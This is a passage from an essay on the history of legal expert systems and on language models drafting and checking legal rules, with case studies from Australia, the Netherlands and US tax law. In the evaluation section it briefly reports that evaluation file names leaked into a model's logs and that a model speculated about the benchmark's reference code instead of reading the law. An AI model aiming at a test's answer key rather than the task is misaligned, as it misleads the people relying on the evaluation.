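Burgess and colleagues expected the Statements to remain "extremely volatile", because statutes, court decisions and medical evidence would keep changing. The system therefore let the department's own experts, who were not programmers, update the medical rules in the knowledge base and send them straight to the offices. By 2001 there were more than 260 Statements.

A second audit that year, the Australian National Audit Office's *Information Technology in the Department of Veterans' Affairs* (2001), found that the system was meeting the department's targets for quality and service. But several change requests that the department itself classed as major had waited more than six months. The department replied that it ranked requests against its other priorities, and that a change could seem major to the person requesting it but matter little overall. This may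 be true, but it also means that seven years after launch the program was competing for maintenance money with everything else the department ran.

The software around the 1994 program aged badly. The Australian National Audit Office's 2017–18 audit, *Efficiency of Veterans Service Delivery by the Department of Veterans' Affairs*, describes a department that depended on more than 200 ageing systems. A government review in 2013 had found "a high risk of catastrophic failure" in those that supported rehabilitation and compensation. That finding covered a group of systems and doesn't show that the 1994 program itself was at high risk. Some of the work then moved to the integrated support hub, a new system meant to replace 18 old ones, but iTnews' *DVA claims hindered by processing system flaws* reported that the auditors had found weaknesses in it too.

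The gains in speed did not last either. Shayne Neumann's *Review of DVA Claims Processing Buried While Delays Continue to Blow Out* (2021) puts the average processing time for disability pension claims at 271 days in September 2021, up from 226 three months before. Neumann was an opposition politician, and his page cites the department's answers to the Senate. Before the program, the average was 157 days. A year later, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the veteran compensation claim backlog*, 45,226 claims were waiting for an officer to take them on. The department hired over 500 more staff, and AAP's *'Blows me away'* reports that the department's target became processing half of claims within 100 days.

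Much of this had little to do with the quality of the rules. The *DVA claims process diagnostic* (2022) found that claims had grown by 48% a year from 2019 to 2021, and processing could not keep up. By then, veterans also came under three compensation Acts, and a single claim could involve more than one. Any program from 1994 would have needed a great deal of further work to handle that.

The Statements have lasted better than the software. They still have the force of law, and for some conditions the department now uses military service records to satisfy them, so veterans no longer have to fill in a questionnaire about what they did. The older approach has also worked again on a smaller scale. iTnews' *DVA adopts DTA's playbook for digital claims overhaul* describes an online form that adapts to changes in the governing legislation. The form cut the average time for rehabilitation claims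 from 107 days to 30.

### Two Dutch programs for the same job

Two systems were designed to help Dutch municipal officials decide claims under the General Assistance Act, the country's basic welfare law, but only one was widely used. According to Svensson (2002), several studies found that Tessec, an expert system developed in the 1980s, could improve these decisions. Municipalities did not adopt it, and its development stopped. By about 2002 they were widely using a newer family of programs, the MR systems, which performed the same tasks and were "in fact very similar" to Tessec.

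Tessec, like MYCIN, did well in evaluations, but these did not show that anyone would want to use it at work. *Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (Groothuis, 2006) lists two publications on Tessec among laboratory experiments.

Groothuis also studied MR-ABW, an MR system from a Dutch software company that about 20% of municipalities used daily. The official answered questions, and the system showed an interim conclusion after each answer and drafted a report and a decision. Groothuis randomly selected 30 of the 1,145 decisions one municipality had made on first applications in 1999 and checked them against the Act and the general rules of administrative law.

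The 30 decisions contained 25 errors. Only one was in a task that the program fully supported, probably because an official gave the program a wrong answer. Another 16 were in tasks that it supported incompletely, and eight were in tasks where it gave no help. Eleven of the 16 were badly explained decisions, in which officials could have corrected the program's draft text but did not. The other five concerned penalties. The program drafted the penalty but left officials to consider the claimant's circumstances, as the Act required, and they did not.

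This is a small sample from one municipality, and Groothuis had no comparison group of officials working without the program. The counts also don't show how many tasks of each kind the officials performed, so they are not error rates. Still, the five penalty cases suggest that a program can draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. Municipalities had turned down Tessec despite its good evaluations, and some years later many were using a similar program. In the municipality Groothuis studied, decisions made with that program averaged nearly one error each.

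### Why the second program succeeded

*The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making* (Svensson, 2002) explains the acceptance of the new programs by a change in attitudes to legislation during the 1990s. It links their acceptance to the role of national regulation, the professional status of the officials, and closer scrutiny of welfare offices. Legal scholars and social scientists had objected to such programs, and Svensson thought the objections had some validity, but they had not prevented the programs' adoption.

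An official who sees welfare work as a profession, and the Act as one consideration among several, will find a program that applies the Act intrusive. But the same program protects officials when outsiders are checking whether each decision follows national rules. Officials with a weaker claim to professional independence are presumably also less able to refuse the program than the doctors who ignored MYCIN were.

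Other explanations are possible. Computers became much cheaper and more common between the two programs, and MR-ABW could run on an ordinary personal computer or an office network. *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice* (Timmer and Rietveld, 2019) points out that offices in the earlier period were far less digitised and kept most legal information on paper. The MR systems may also have had better salespeople, or worked better with the other software that municipalities used.

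Hardware probably explains part of the difference, but I doubt it explains most of it. The largest Dutch cities could presumably have paid for the computers in the 1980s if they had wanted Tessec, and the social security service that used JURICAS evidently had suitable machines by 1991. The Dutch housing ministry also developed its own expert system in the late 1980s, which went into use. None of this proves that attitudes were decisive, because Svensson's evidence is one failure followed by one success, and many other things changed in between.

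### Survivors under other names

The housing ministry's system, IHS, decided applications for help with housing costs. Groothuis reports that it processed 75% of applications without human involvement. In the other 25%, an official supplied some of the information. IHS wrote every decision, printed it and put it in an envelope, and nobody read the letter before it went out. In the year from July 1997, the ministry made 1,031,000 decisions on first applications.

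Groothuis checked 200 of these and found no errors in the content of the decisions. Sixteen gave inadequate reasons, because some of the standard paragraphs left out steps in the calculation, and there were five procedural errors. Finding no content errors in a sample of 200 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean some 15,000 wrong decisions that year. The program could follow the rules exactly because, though complicated, they left no room for judgement.

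Other Dutch agencies work in a similar way. Programs issue traffic fines automatically. Timmer and Rietveld report that the tax, employee insurance and social insurance agencies together redistribute more than 150 billion euros a year, mainly through automated or nearly automated decisions. Full automation works when the data are objective and available and the choices are binary, such as whether an income is above or below a limit.

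Tax preparation software belongs on the same list. A program such as TurboTax asks about the user's income, family and expenses, applies rules that tax specialists have worked out, and fills in the return. It is effectively an expert system, even if its programmers did not separate the knowledge base from the inference engine. A great many people rely on it every year.

Groothuis calls the programs behind Dutch tax decisions and traffic fines "expert systems", but most people stopped using that name. Timmer and Rietveld repeat Leith's observation that by about 2000 most researchers had switched to "decision support", because "expert system" sounded too ambitious. The developers of the Australian program called it an expert system in 1994, but by 2001 the auditors were calling it a "computer-assisted decision support system".

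This habit makes the history look worse than it was, but how much worse depends on what one counts. It does not affect Gill's survival rate, since renaming a system later would not have removed it from the 1987 catalogue. Adding a few Dutch agencies and tax programs to a list of legal systems would not change the proportion of successes much either. The effect is much larger if one counts decisions, because IHS probably decided more cases in a week than most of the famous legal prototypes did in their whole existence.

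Governments and companies have also abandoned plenty of rule-based software that nobody called an expert system, so a fair count would have to include those failures as well as the successes. The systems that survived did something narrower than many early researchers had hoped for. They applied settled rules to large numbers of ordinary cases and left people to argue about what the law meant.

### Conditions of success

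The systems that lasted all handled many similar cases and applied policy that an authority had written down. Each also had an institution that was responsible for the decisions and could make the program part of its staff's work. The table compares these systems with some that did not last, though several of its entries are matters of judgement.

| System | Many similar cases | Policy written down by an authority | Institution able to require use | What happened |
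|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian veterans' claims | Yes | Yes, once the Statements existed | Yes | In use from 1994 |
| Dutch housing assistance (IHS) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Millions of decisions |
| MR systems | Yes | Largely | Yes, each municipality for its own staff | Widely used by about 2002 |
| Tessec | Yes | Largely | Yes, but municipalities did not choose to | Not adopted |
| Canadian sentencing databases | Yes | No | No | Closed or fell out of use |
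| Latent Damage System | Few for any one solicitor | Partly, in statute and case law | No | Little evidence of regular use |
| Tax preparation software | Yes | Yes | No, but people must file returns | Very widely used |

The Latent Damage System lacked a steady supply of cases. Most solicitors would rarely have had a client with hidden damage, so they would have had to relearn the program each time, for little benefit. Nobody could make solicitors use it either, so it is an imperfect test of whether the number of cases mattered. Timmer and Rietveld's interviews with 15 people, most of whom worked with such systems in Dutch legal practice, provide a better test. Legal departments had automated routine agreements that they produced in large numbers, such as confidentiality agreements, but few complex contracts. One department saved about 5% of its budget this way. The departments and software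 were similar for both kinds of contract, so the difference was probably due to how many contracts there were and how alike they were.

The need for a written policy is clearest in the Australian department's own history. The department had the cases, authority over its staff and, from 1989, a licence for SoftLaw's shell. But it had no agreed policy on the common medical conditions, and its offices kept reaching different results. The Canadian sentencing databases are a harder test because judges could use them, but the sentences they displayed had no authority as policy.

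A statute does not always state the policy in a form that a program can use. Timmer and Rietveld describe research by Mariette Lokin, who found that the models behind rule-based systems at the Dutch tax and immigration agencies often did not come from a direct analysis of the legislation. The written policy that a program applies may therefore be an agency's own reading of the law, which is enough to keep the program running even if the reading is wrong.

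Tessec shows that institutional control, the power to require use, is not enough. Municipalities could have told their welfare staff to use Tessec, as they later did with the MR systems, but if Svensson is right, they had no reason to in the 1980s. The housing ministry had a reason, because it made the decisions itself and would have had to pay staff to make a million of them by hand. The Australian department had reasons too, in a critical audit and a large bill for appeals.

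Professionals tend to decide for themselves whether to use a system when nobody can require them to. JURICAS's developers counted over a hundred lawyers as users, but the system did not last. Timmer and Rietveld's interviewees said that lawyers still avoided rule-based programs that did not save them time, and often went back to their word processors even when their organisation had bought contract software.

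Tax preparation software does not fit this condition as I have stated it, because no tax office makes people buy TurboTax. But the law makes them file a return, which takes hours by hand, and the software lets them finish sooner. It seems to be enough that the task is compulsory and that the person who has to do it gains from the program. By Leith's account, CASE offered magistrates no such gain.

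These conditions come from a handful of systems whose outcomes were already known, so they are more a reasonable summary of the past than a tested theory. They also tend to occur together. A large agency with a million similar cases usually has written rules, authority over its staff and a budget, and the budget may matter most. The Australian department could absorb a doubling of costs and keep paying for changes afterwards. A small firm or university project would have had much more trouble replacing the people who maintained its program.

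Later automated systems that did serious harm show that these conditions do not guarantee good decisions either. The United States Department of Veterans Affairs handles many similar claims, has written rules and has full authority over its staff. In 2021 it introduced a program that collected blood pressure readings from medical records and summarised them for the officials who rate claims. *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023) reports that the department's inspector general found the program had contributed to inaccurate ratings in 27% of claims for high blood pressure. In two samples of 30 summaries each, 37% and 57% were deficient. The errors began when the program gathered facts from the records, before any official applied a rule.

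## Was getting knowledge out of experts the obstacle, and have language models removed it?

Before an expert system could decide anything, somebody had to write its rules. This was usually the job of a "knowledge engineer", a programmer who learned enough of a field to question its experts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls DENDRAL, a program for chemists, the first expert system. DENDRAL owed much of its success to a large store of explicit knowledge, and later builders expected to need one too. Collecting this knowledge was so slow that people in the field called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

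### The knowledge engineer's work

Suppose an insurer in 1985 wanted a program to value claims for broken wrists, much as RAND's program valued product liability claims. The work would have gone roughly like this:

1. The engineer asks an experienced claims adjuster to value some recent claims aloud. She explains that when a fracture heals fully, she adds a standard sum to the medical bills and lost wages.
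2. The engineer writes this down as a rule.
3. The program values twenty closed claims that did not come up in the interview. It is close on most of them, but for one it gives half of what the insurer paid.
4. The adjuster looks at the file and remembers that the claimant's lawyer was known for taking small cases to trial. The insurer had paid extra to avoid one.
5. The engineer adds an exception and runs all the earlier claims again, because a new exception can spoil an answer that used to be right. Then they turn to the next wrong answer.

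This could go on for months, and every round needed the adjuster's time. Susskind listed experts' reluctance to give up billable hours among the field's obstacles. Experts also often recognise a type of case without being able to explain how. The adjuster had left out the lawyer unintentionally and remembered only when she saw a wrong answer.

A second adjuster might have valued the claim differently, and the engineer had no authority to choose between them. Legal experts also disagree. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of human rights cases in which two experts did not agree well on which words mattered to the outcome. Much of a lawyer's skill also lies outside doctrine, such as knowing which papers a court office will send back and whether a witness will hold up under questioning, and few lawyers have ever had to write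 that down.

The difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts limited how many systems people could build, but it doesn't explain why most of the finished systems in Gill's study fell out of use. One related cause Gill found was that developers left, presumably taking with them the knowledge of why each rule was there.

"Knowledge acquisition" also covers three jobs: reading the written law, capturing unwritten practice, and settling what the policy should be. The Imperial College group worked almost entirely on reading the law, RAND captured a good deal of unwritten practice, and the Australian veterans' department settled policy when it wrote its Statements of Principle. Language models have changed some of these jobs much more than others.

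### Reading the written law

Kevin Ashley's review *AI and Law Milestones* (West Virginia Law Review, 2026) describes a shift from top-down programs, in which people wrote out legal knowledge and applied it to facts, to bottom-up programs, which find patterns in the texts of past decisions. Language models are an extreme case of the bottom-up approach. Yet researchers now use them for the top-down work of extracting rules from regulations, inferring rules from cases and finding ambiguities in statutes.

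In an early experiment, Janatian, Westermann and colleagues (2023), in *From Text to Structure*, gave GPT-4 forty articles of the Civil Code of Quebec, chosen because each made sense without the others. One requires an adopter to be at least 18 years older than the person adopted, unless that person is the child of the adopter's spouse. GPT-4 had to turn each article into a decision path, a set of linked questions leading to an outcome. Four of the researchers, all with some legal education, drew their own paths and then judged the model's.

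They rated 16 of the 40 paths correct, 20 in need of slight adjustment, and four useful only as a starting point. Eleven paths left out part of the article, and five contained something GPT-4 had invented. GPT-4 got 11 of the 18 easy articles right but only two of the eight hard ones. In a blind comparison, though, the judges preferred GPT-4's path 15 times and the human one 16 times, with nine ties. In five cases, an annotator found a mistake in their own path by reading GPT-4's.

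The annotators needed between three and seven minutes for a typical article, and a little over three hours for all forty. GPT-4 took less than half a minute per article. That saves time, but people were not slow either when an article stood alone. A whole Act full of cross-references takes much longer, as Sadri's two months on the British Nationality Act showed.

One of GPT-4's mistakes resembles the trouble the Imperial group had with negation. If an article lets a landlord end a lease when the rent is three weeks late, that does not mean a tenant who pays on time is safe, because another article may give the landlord a different ground. GPT-4 sometimes made this kind of invalid inference despite instructions in the prompt not to.

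Mistakes like this are dangerous because the program still runs. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four translations of legal norms into code by a model from January 2024. People corrected and accepted the code, but three of the translations still contained errors that nobody noticed until the paper was being written. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a result that GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid code for French tax law 88.8% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of how often the code stated the law correctly, because syntactically valid code can still misstate the law.

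Newer models write working code more reliably, but they still interpret statutes differently from one another. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models from early 2026 encode ten provisions of European Union law as trees of conditions. They then used a solver, a program that searches for combinations of facts that satisfy given logical conditions, to find cases where two encodings gave different answers. About half of the 304 pairs of encodings with enough in common to compare gave different answers on at least one case.

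Some of the disagreements were plain errors. For example, one model required two conditions for a term to count as not individually negotiated under the directive on unfair contract terms, when either should have been enough. Other disagreements reflected real disputes about what a provision means. The models had only the provision, without the definitions, guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult, so the experiment probably understates what they could do with better materials.

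### Letting a rule engine compute the result

If a language model can draft rules, it can write them as a program once, and an ordinary rule engine can then compute every case the same way. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) built such a system for American income tax and measured how much it helped.

Their system treats each computed line of a tax form as a small function. For example, the form for itemised deductions caps the deduction for state and local taxes. For most people in 2025, the cap is $40,000, less 30% of any income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. Someone with an income of $550,000 has a cap of $25,000. A model reads the official instructions and writes the functions, which total more than 10,000 lines of code in the finished program. The system then recomputes sample returns that people have already prepared, finds the lines it got wrong, and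 has the model rewrite only the functions for those lines.

The final test used returns written by accountants that the system had not seen. The table gives the share of returns for 2025 in which every checked line was correct. In "general debugging", the model was given the test results but had to find the faulty functions itself.

| Model | Answers directly, with web search | Writes the program in one pass | After general debugging | After line-by-line repair |
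|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% (no web search) | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | No figure | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6's first program was nearly perfect. Claude Opus 5.5's first program scored lower than its direct answers and beat them only after testing and repair. The direct-answer scores differ by multiples of 2 percentage points and the program scores by multiples of 2.5, which would fit 50 and 40 returns, so the two sets of scores may not cover exactly the same cases. On 2024 returns, GPT-6's first program got all 51 right, but general debugging then lowered its score to 86.3%.

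One wrong function can make many returns wrong. In the 2024 test, after line-by-line repair, an older model, GPT-5.5, got 91.4% of lines right but only 35.3% of returns. This was mainly because it had misprogrammed the line that computes the refund, which made the return wrong for everyone owed a refund.

These results come from an unusually favourable area. The tax authority had already turned the statute into line-by-line instructions for ordinary taxpayers, so much of the interpretation was done before any model was given the text. Han and colleagues chose tax forms partly because they are so close to software. The authority's own filing program, Direct File, cost at least $16 million and took more than two years, which gives some idea of the stakes, although a public service involves much more than writing rules.

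Models can also work alongside a rule-based system. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways of combining the two. In one, a model reads documents and proposes facts, each with a quotation, and the program can check that the quotation appears in the document before a rule accepts the fact. This check might have caught some of the errors the American veterans' program made when gathering blood pressure readings, though a model can still misinterpret a genuine quotation. The catalogue also reports cases in which a model alone did at least as well as the combined system.

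In the opposite arrangement, the rules reach the conclusion and the model explains it. *Large Language Models and Explainable Law* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the output of CrossJustice, a rule-based program on the rights of criminal suspects. In the paper's example, Mario faces charges in Poland and does not understand Polish, and the program correctly finds that he has a right to a translation. GPT-4's explanation was readable but got one step wrong. Under the rule, the document counted as essential because it contained the charge, but GPT-4 wrote that Mario had "essential documents related to the charge". It got the same fact right when explaining the result under Polish law.

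An applicant who relied on such an explanation could appeal on the wrong point, even though the decision was sound. *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that gives the model relevant legal texts at each step. Experts judged the new explanations but did not score them, so it is hard to tell how much more reliable they became.

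### Practice and policy

The experiments so far started from published text, so they don't test whether models can capture what experts do but never write down. A model's training data probably includes many manuals and forum posts by practitioners, but it is less likely to include anything about how a particular benefits office treats a claimant who arrives without papers.

Practice sometimes leaves records that make it unnecessary to interview experts. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) studied a Korean law that gives small and medium-sized companies advantages in tax, finance and public procurement. Listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae wrote a rule from the law and compared it with 10,901 of these statements.

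The law lets a company that outgrows the limits keep its status for three years, but it can be read as starting that period on either of two dates. In one comparison, the choice of date changed the answer for 370 statements, and the companies had followed the earlier date in 280 of them. Bae adopted the earlier date, which also fitted the companies held back for checking, and a practising lawyer agreed with this reading. The records show only what companies did, which may not be what the law requires, but they provided in bulk the information that a knowledge engineer would have had to ask for one company at a time.

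The adjuster's knowledge of the claimant's lawyer is harder to recover, because the file may record the payment but not the reason for it. A model could presumably conduct the interview, draft the rules and rerun the old cases overnight. That would shorten steps 2, 3 and 5 of her sessions, but she would still have to look at the wrong answers and remember why they were wrong.

Settling the policy is the part of the work that language models have changed least. A model could probably draft guidelines for 130 medical conditions in an afternoon, but they wouldn't be binding until a department or legislature adopted them. A model also can't decide whether an insurer ought to pay more to people with aggressive lawyers. It can help by showing where someone needs to decide. In Vernie and Grabmair's experiment, for example, eight models split four to four on whether European law bans a system that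 sorts people by race for the police. Official guidance and campaigners also disagree on this point.

A single model can also settle such a question without anyone noticing. An engineer who found a gap in the law usually had to ask somebody how to fill it. Janatian and colleagues found that when an article was ambiguous, GPT-4 occasionally filled the gap with a reasonable assumption that was not in the text. A reviewer who sees only the finished rule may not realise there was a choice to make.

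Some governments try to settle these questions while drafting the law, which gives the work of making rules precise to people with the authority to do it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began a programme for this in 2018, and Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year.

### Has the bottleneck moved to evaluation?

The insurer had already settled the claims it used as test cases, so each came with an answer. A team using rules written by a language model needs such answers too, and needs more of them, because a model can write rules much faster than lawyers can check them. Someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer, choose cases that test the exceptions, and explain local practice. Santosh and colleagues think language models ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck considerably, but they also call evaluation in this field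 underdeveloped, partly because many legal tasks have no well-defined right answer.

Even the perfect tax score depends on how much the test covered. The returns used for repair covered over 90% of the lines on the forms but only 44% of the branches, which are alternative routes through a calculation, such as the one for married people who file separately. The accountants' returns covered about 73% of the branches, so more than a quarter could have contained errors without affecting the 100% result.

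A second problem is that whoever writes a test often works out the answers from the same law the program was given. A program that misreads the law in the same way as the test writer can then score well. Bae measured this by scoring model-written rules twice, once against Bae's own rule and once against what the companies had reported. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had all the relevant provisions, its rules agreed with Bae's in 98.9% of cases and with the companies' reports in 89.0%.

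Bae's own rule matched the companies' reports only 89.1% of the time, and most of the disagreements in a sample seemed to come from missing facts, such as who owned a company. Companies can also misreport their status, so the disagreements don't show that a tenth of the decisions were mistaken. The comparison between different sets of materials is more informative. Giving Gemini the relevant provisions instead of a short fixed list raised its score by 2.1 points against Bae's rule but by only 0.6 points against the companies' reports.

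Some of that drop is to be expected, because a program that matches a flawed answer key more closely also reproduces more of its errors. Bae estimates that this effect alone would have reduced the gain to about 1.6 points. The rest of the drop suggests that the extra material partly helped Gemini reproduce Bae's reading even where that reading was wrong. Bae treats this analysis as exploratory, and one of the four models tested did not show the pattern.

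Building the better answer key was itself laborious. The first program to extract each company's status from its report got about 2% of the labels wrong. Correcting those errors changed a nearly even split on one disputed provision into a clear majority for one reading, 130 of 189 statements. The work took an audit, a hand check of 200 reports, and a second person who judged 385 reports without seeing the first set of answers.

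Models can also do some of the work of writing the tests and marking the answers well. Han and colleagues took 50 functions that Claude Opus 5.5 had written and asked another AI tool, Claude Code, either to prove that each matched the reference version or to find an input on which they differed. It proved 43 equivalent and found differences in the other seven. Six of these were errors by Opus. In the seventh, the reference was wrong because it used $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

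Vernie and Grabmair's method goes further because it needs no answer key. The solver finds cases on which two encodings give different answers, and a model turns them into short stories about people and companies for a lawyer to judge. This produced 148 cases for the ten provisions, and judging them is much less work than reading ninety encodings line by line. But the method cannot find an error that both encodings share. For example, when encoding the rules on unfair contract terms, two models treated one way of showing that a term was not negotiated as the only way, so comparing their encodings would not have revealed the error.

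Models also vary in how reliably they mark work. Vernie and Grabmair used one to decide which conditions in different encodings meant the same thing. Of three candidates, only Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent results when they repeated the task, though its matches could still have been wrong. Bae had to discard a first round of results because the names of evaluation files had appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In a later run, a model speculated in its working notes about "the benchmark author's reference code" instead of reading the law.

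Automatic repair can hide the same difficulty. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system that encodes financial law and the facts of a known violation, then checks that the two conflict. If they don't, it rewrites the encoding until they do. This is a sensible way to catch a mistranslation, but if the case wasn't really a violation, the system will keep changing the rules until they support the wrong answer.

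Language models have therefore removed only part of the obstacle. Models and solvers can now do much of the checking when two versions of a rule should agree, and this checking improves even the reference versions. But they need outside help to check whether a rule matches what the law requires or what an office does. Tax returns, company reports and settled claims can provide some of that help, but Bae notes that independent records on this scale are rare in law. An office without such records has to ask its experienced staff to decide test cases by hand, and their time was already scarce when knowledge engineers wanted to interview them.

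## Can a machine apply legal words whose meaning is not settled in advance?

Some test cases will divide an office's experienced staff, even if they all know the law well. A statute may require "reasonable" care or "good character", and two officers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the words apply. Leith and other critics saw this open texture as a main reason expert systems would fail in law. Language models handle ordinary words far better than any rule base did, but that solves only part of the problem.

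### Vehicles in the park

The standard account comes from H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, whose book *The Concept of Law* (1961) discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that general words have a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt", phrases that *Closing the Loop* quotes. An ordinary car is in the core, but a bicycle or a toy car is in the penumbra, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely will not settle whether the ban applies to it. Hart thought that a judge then has to exercise discretion, for instance by asking whether the ban is meant to protect quiet or safety.

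Legislatures often leave the meaning of legal words unsettled on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that they use words such as "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable" to give courts discretion, so that judges can deal with cases nobody foresaw. A programmer who fixes the meaning of "reasonable" in advance therefore makes a decision that the legislature left to the courts.

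Hart had first published the park example in 1958, and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied the same year. Fuller imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet few people would be sure that the ban covers it. Fuller concluded that readers need to know what a rule is for even when its words seem clear.

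### Is any rule safe from argument?

Leith went further than Hart, arguing that a rule looks clear only until somebody has a reason to contest it, and that lawyers are paid to find such reasons. On this view, a programmer who writes down a rule records only how it was understood before the next argument.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from Anne Gardner, who wrote an early legal expert system on contract law. She later worked for the Special Master, the official whom the United States Supreme Court appointed to hear a dispute between Alaska and the federal government. Both claimed areas of seabed that might hold oil, and the outcome depended partly on whether southern Harrison Bay was legally a "bay".

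A 1958 treaty defines "bay" in two sentences. The first says that a bay is a "well-marked indentation" that contains "landlocked waters" and is more than a mere curve in the coast. The second says that an indentation is not a bay unless its area is at least that of a semicircle whose diameter is the line across its mouth. Most programmers would write this as two requirements joined by "and". Gardner reports in *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning* that Alaska instead argued that any indentation that passed the semicircle test was a bay. The wording does not support this reading, but scholars had raised the same possibility, and the Master rejected it only after going through the treaty's drafting history.

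He then had to apply the first sentence, but could not establish whether its phrases were separate requirements or one requirement in different words. He eventually treated them as factors and compared the water with five earlier "double-headed" bays, each with two arms. His 565-page report cited more than forty statutes, and Gardner notes that nobody could have known beforehand which ones a rule base would need. She concluded that existing programs could account for only a "disappointingly small" part of the reasoning.

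Defenders of expert systems can reply that a 565-page report to the Supreme Court is about as far from a routine case as law gets. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the researcher Shivam Saran observe in *Judge AI* (2026) that the vast majority of cases settle or otherwise end without a published opinion. Anyone who learns law from published judgments therefore sees a sample selected partly for difficulty, which helps the defenders' argument. The Dutch housing ministry's program decided most applications without human help, and its rules left nothing to argue about.

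But a case can also look routine because nobody had the money or energy to contest it. Before the Australian veterans' department had its program, appeals changed roughly one decision in eight. Some of those changes came from new evidence rather than the meaning of words, but the figure still suggests that easy appeals reveal doubts that would otherwise stay hidden.

Leith seems right that nobody can list in advance which rules will be challenged. But this is a weak objection to a program that handles a million similar applications, provided that someone notices when one is different. Researchers in the 1980s tried to build programs that could detect such cases themselves.

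### Asking the user and flagging the hard question

The simplest way to handle open texture was to ask the user whether the term applied, as the nationality program did with "good character". But an applicant's opinion of her own character does not determine whether she meets the legal requirement.

Gardner's program, published in 1987, was designed to tell easy questions from hard ones. It dealt with offer and acceptance, the part of contract law that determines when two parties have made a deal. Suppose a buyer sends a telegram asking, "Will you supply a carload of salt at this price?" and the seller wires back, "I accept." There is now a contract if the buyer's message was an offer, but if it was only an enquiry, the seller's reply is at most an offer, which the buyer can still decline.

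The program had rules of contract law, some everyday knowledge, and stored examples of how the rules' key terms had applied before. When the rules used a term they did not define, it checked the term's everyday meaning and the examples. If these agreed, it treated the question as easy and moved on. If they conflicted, or two rules competed, it marked the question as hard and worked out what would follow from each answer. This gave a lawyer an outline of the problem with the doubtful points left open.

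This was a sensible division of work, but it had two limits. The program did not answer hard questions, and it recognised only the doubts that its examples contained. A new argument, like Alaska's about the semicircle, could therefore turn an easy question into a hard one, and nothing in the program would show the change.

### HYPO and the argument from precedent

HYPO went further into the hard questions. Kevin Ashley built it as a doctoral project with Edwina Rissland at Amherst, Massachusetts. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* calls it the most influential project in the field. HYPO covered American trade secrets law, under which a company can sue a rival that has improperly used its confidential information.

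Lawyers argue from precedents, but legally similar cases may look nothing alike. In one line of cases that Bench-Capon cites, courts treated a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of fizzy water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because all of them were dangerous without looking it. The program HYPO therefore compared cases by "dimensions", which are legally relevant features that can favour either side to varying degrees. Later programs simplified most of these into "factors", which a case either has or lacks.

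In an invented example of the method, a manufacturer called Alder sues a rival for copying its valve design. The program contains two earlier cases, a similar claim that Birch won and another that Cedar lost.

| Dimension | Alder (new case) | Birch (plaintiff won) | Cedar (defendant won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security measures | Locked up the drawings | Locked up the drawings | Locked up the drawings |
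| Disclosure to outsiders | Showed five firms | Does not apply | Showed fifty firms |
| Competitive advantage | Rival saved two years' work | Rival saved three years' work | Does not apply |

HYPO starts by working out which precedents are closest. Birch shares security and competitive advantage with the new case, and Cedar shares security and disclosure. One precedent outranks another only if it shares everything that the other shares and something more. Neither does here, so both are available, and the argument runs in three steps:

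1. Alder cites Birch. Both companies locked up their drawings, both rivals saved years of work, and Birch won.
2. The rival points out differences. Birch had shown its secret to nobody, and its rival had gained more. The rival then cites Cedar, which also locked up its drawings, told outsiders and lost.
3. Alder answers that Cedar told ten times as many firms, and that nothing in Cedar's case showed the defendant saving any work. To prove that telling five firms is not fatal, Alder would need a third precedent, in which a plaintiff told at least as many and still won.

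The program could also invent cases. It could raise the number of firms from five towards fifty to help a lawyer find the point at which Alder's claim stops seeming fair. HYPO is named after these hypotheticals, though Bench-Capon thinks the finished system used them less than one might have hoped.

In a worked example based on *USM v. Marson*, a real dispute over blind rivets, HYPO found three precedents on the top level. It cited the only one a plaintiff had won, then distinguished it because USM had disclosed secrets to outsiders, and could offer the other two as counterexamples.

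HYPO did not determine which side should win. Its case base held 33 cases described along 13 dimensions. Fitting a statistical boundary between winning and losing cases would have required hundreds or thousands of cases, and the result would not have reproduced how lawyers argue. Some of Ashley's later work did predict outcomes. All of these programs relied on a person to read each case and decide which features it had. Whether Alder's precautions amounted to adequate "security measures" is a question of open texture, and a person had already answered it before the program ran.

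### A judge that always answers

Expert systems that asked the user, flagged the question or argued both sides all left the doubtful decision to a person. A language model given the same dispute will normally return a verdict with reasons. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate readings and a model picks one, bypassing the debate through which people would usually settle it. A model can list the rival readings if the user asks, but most experiments require a single answer, as do many people who use models at work.

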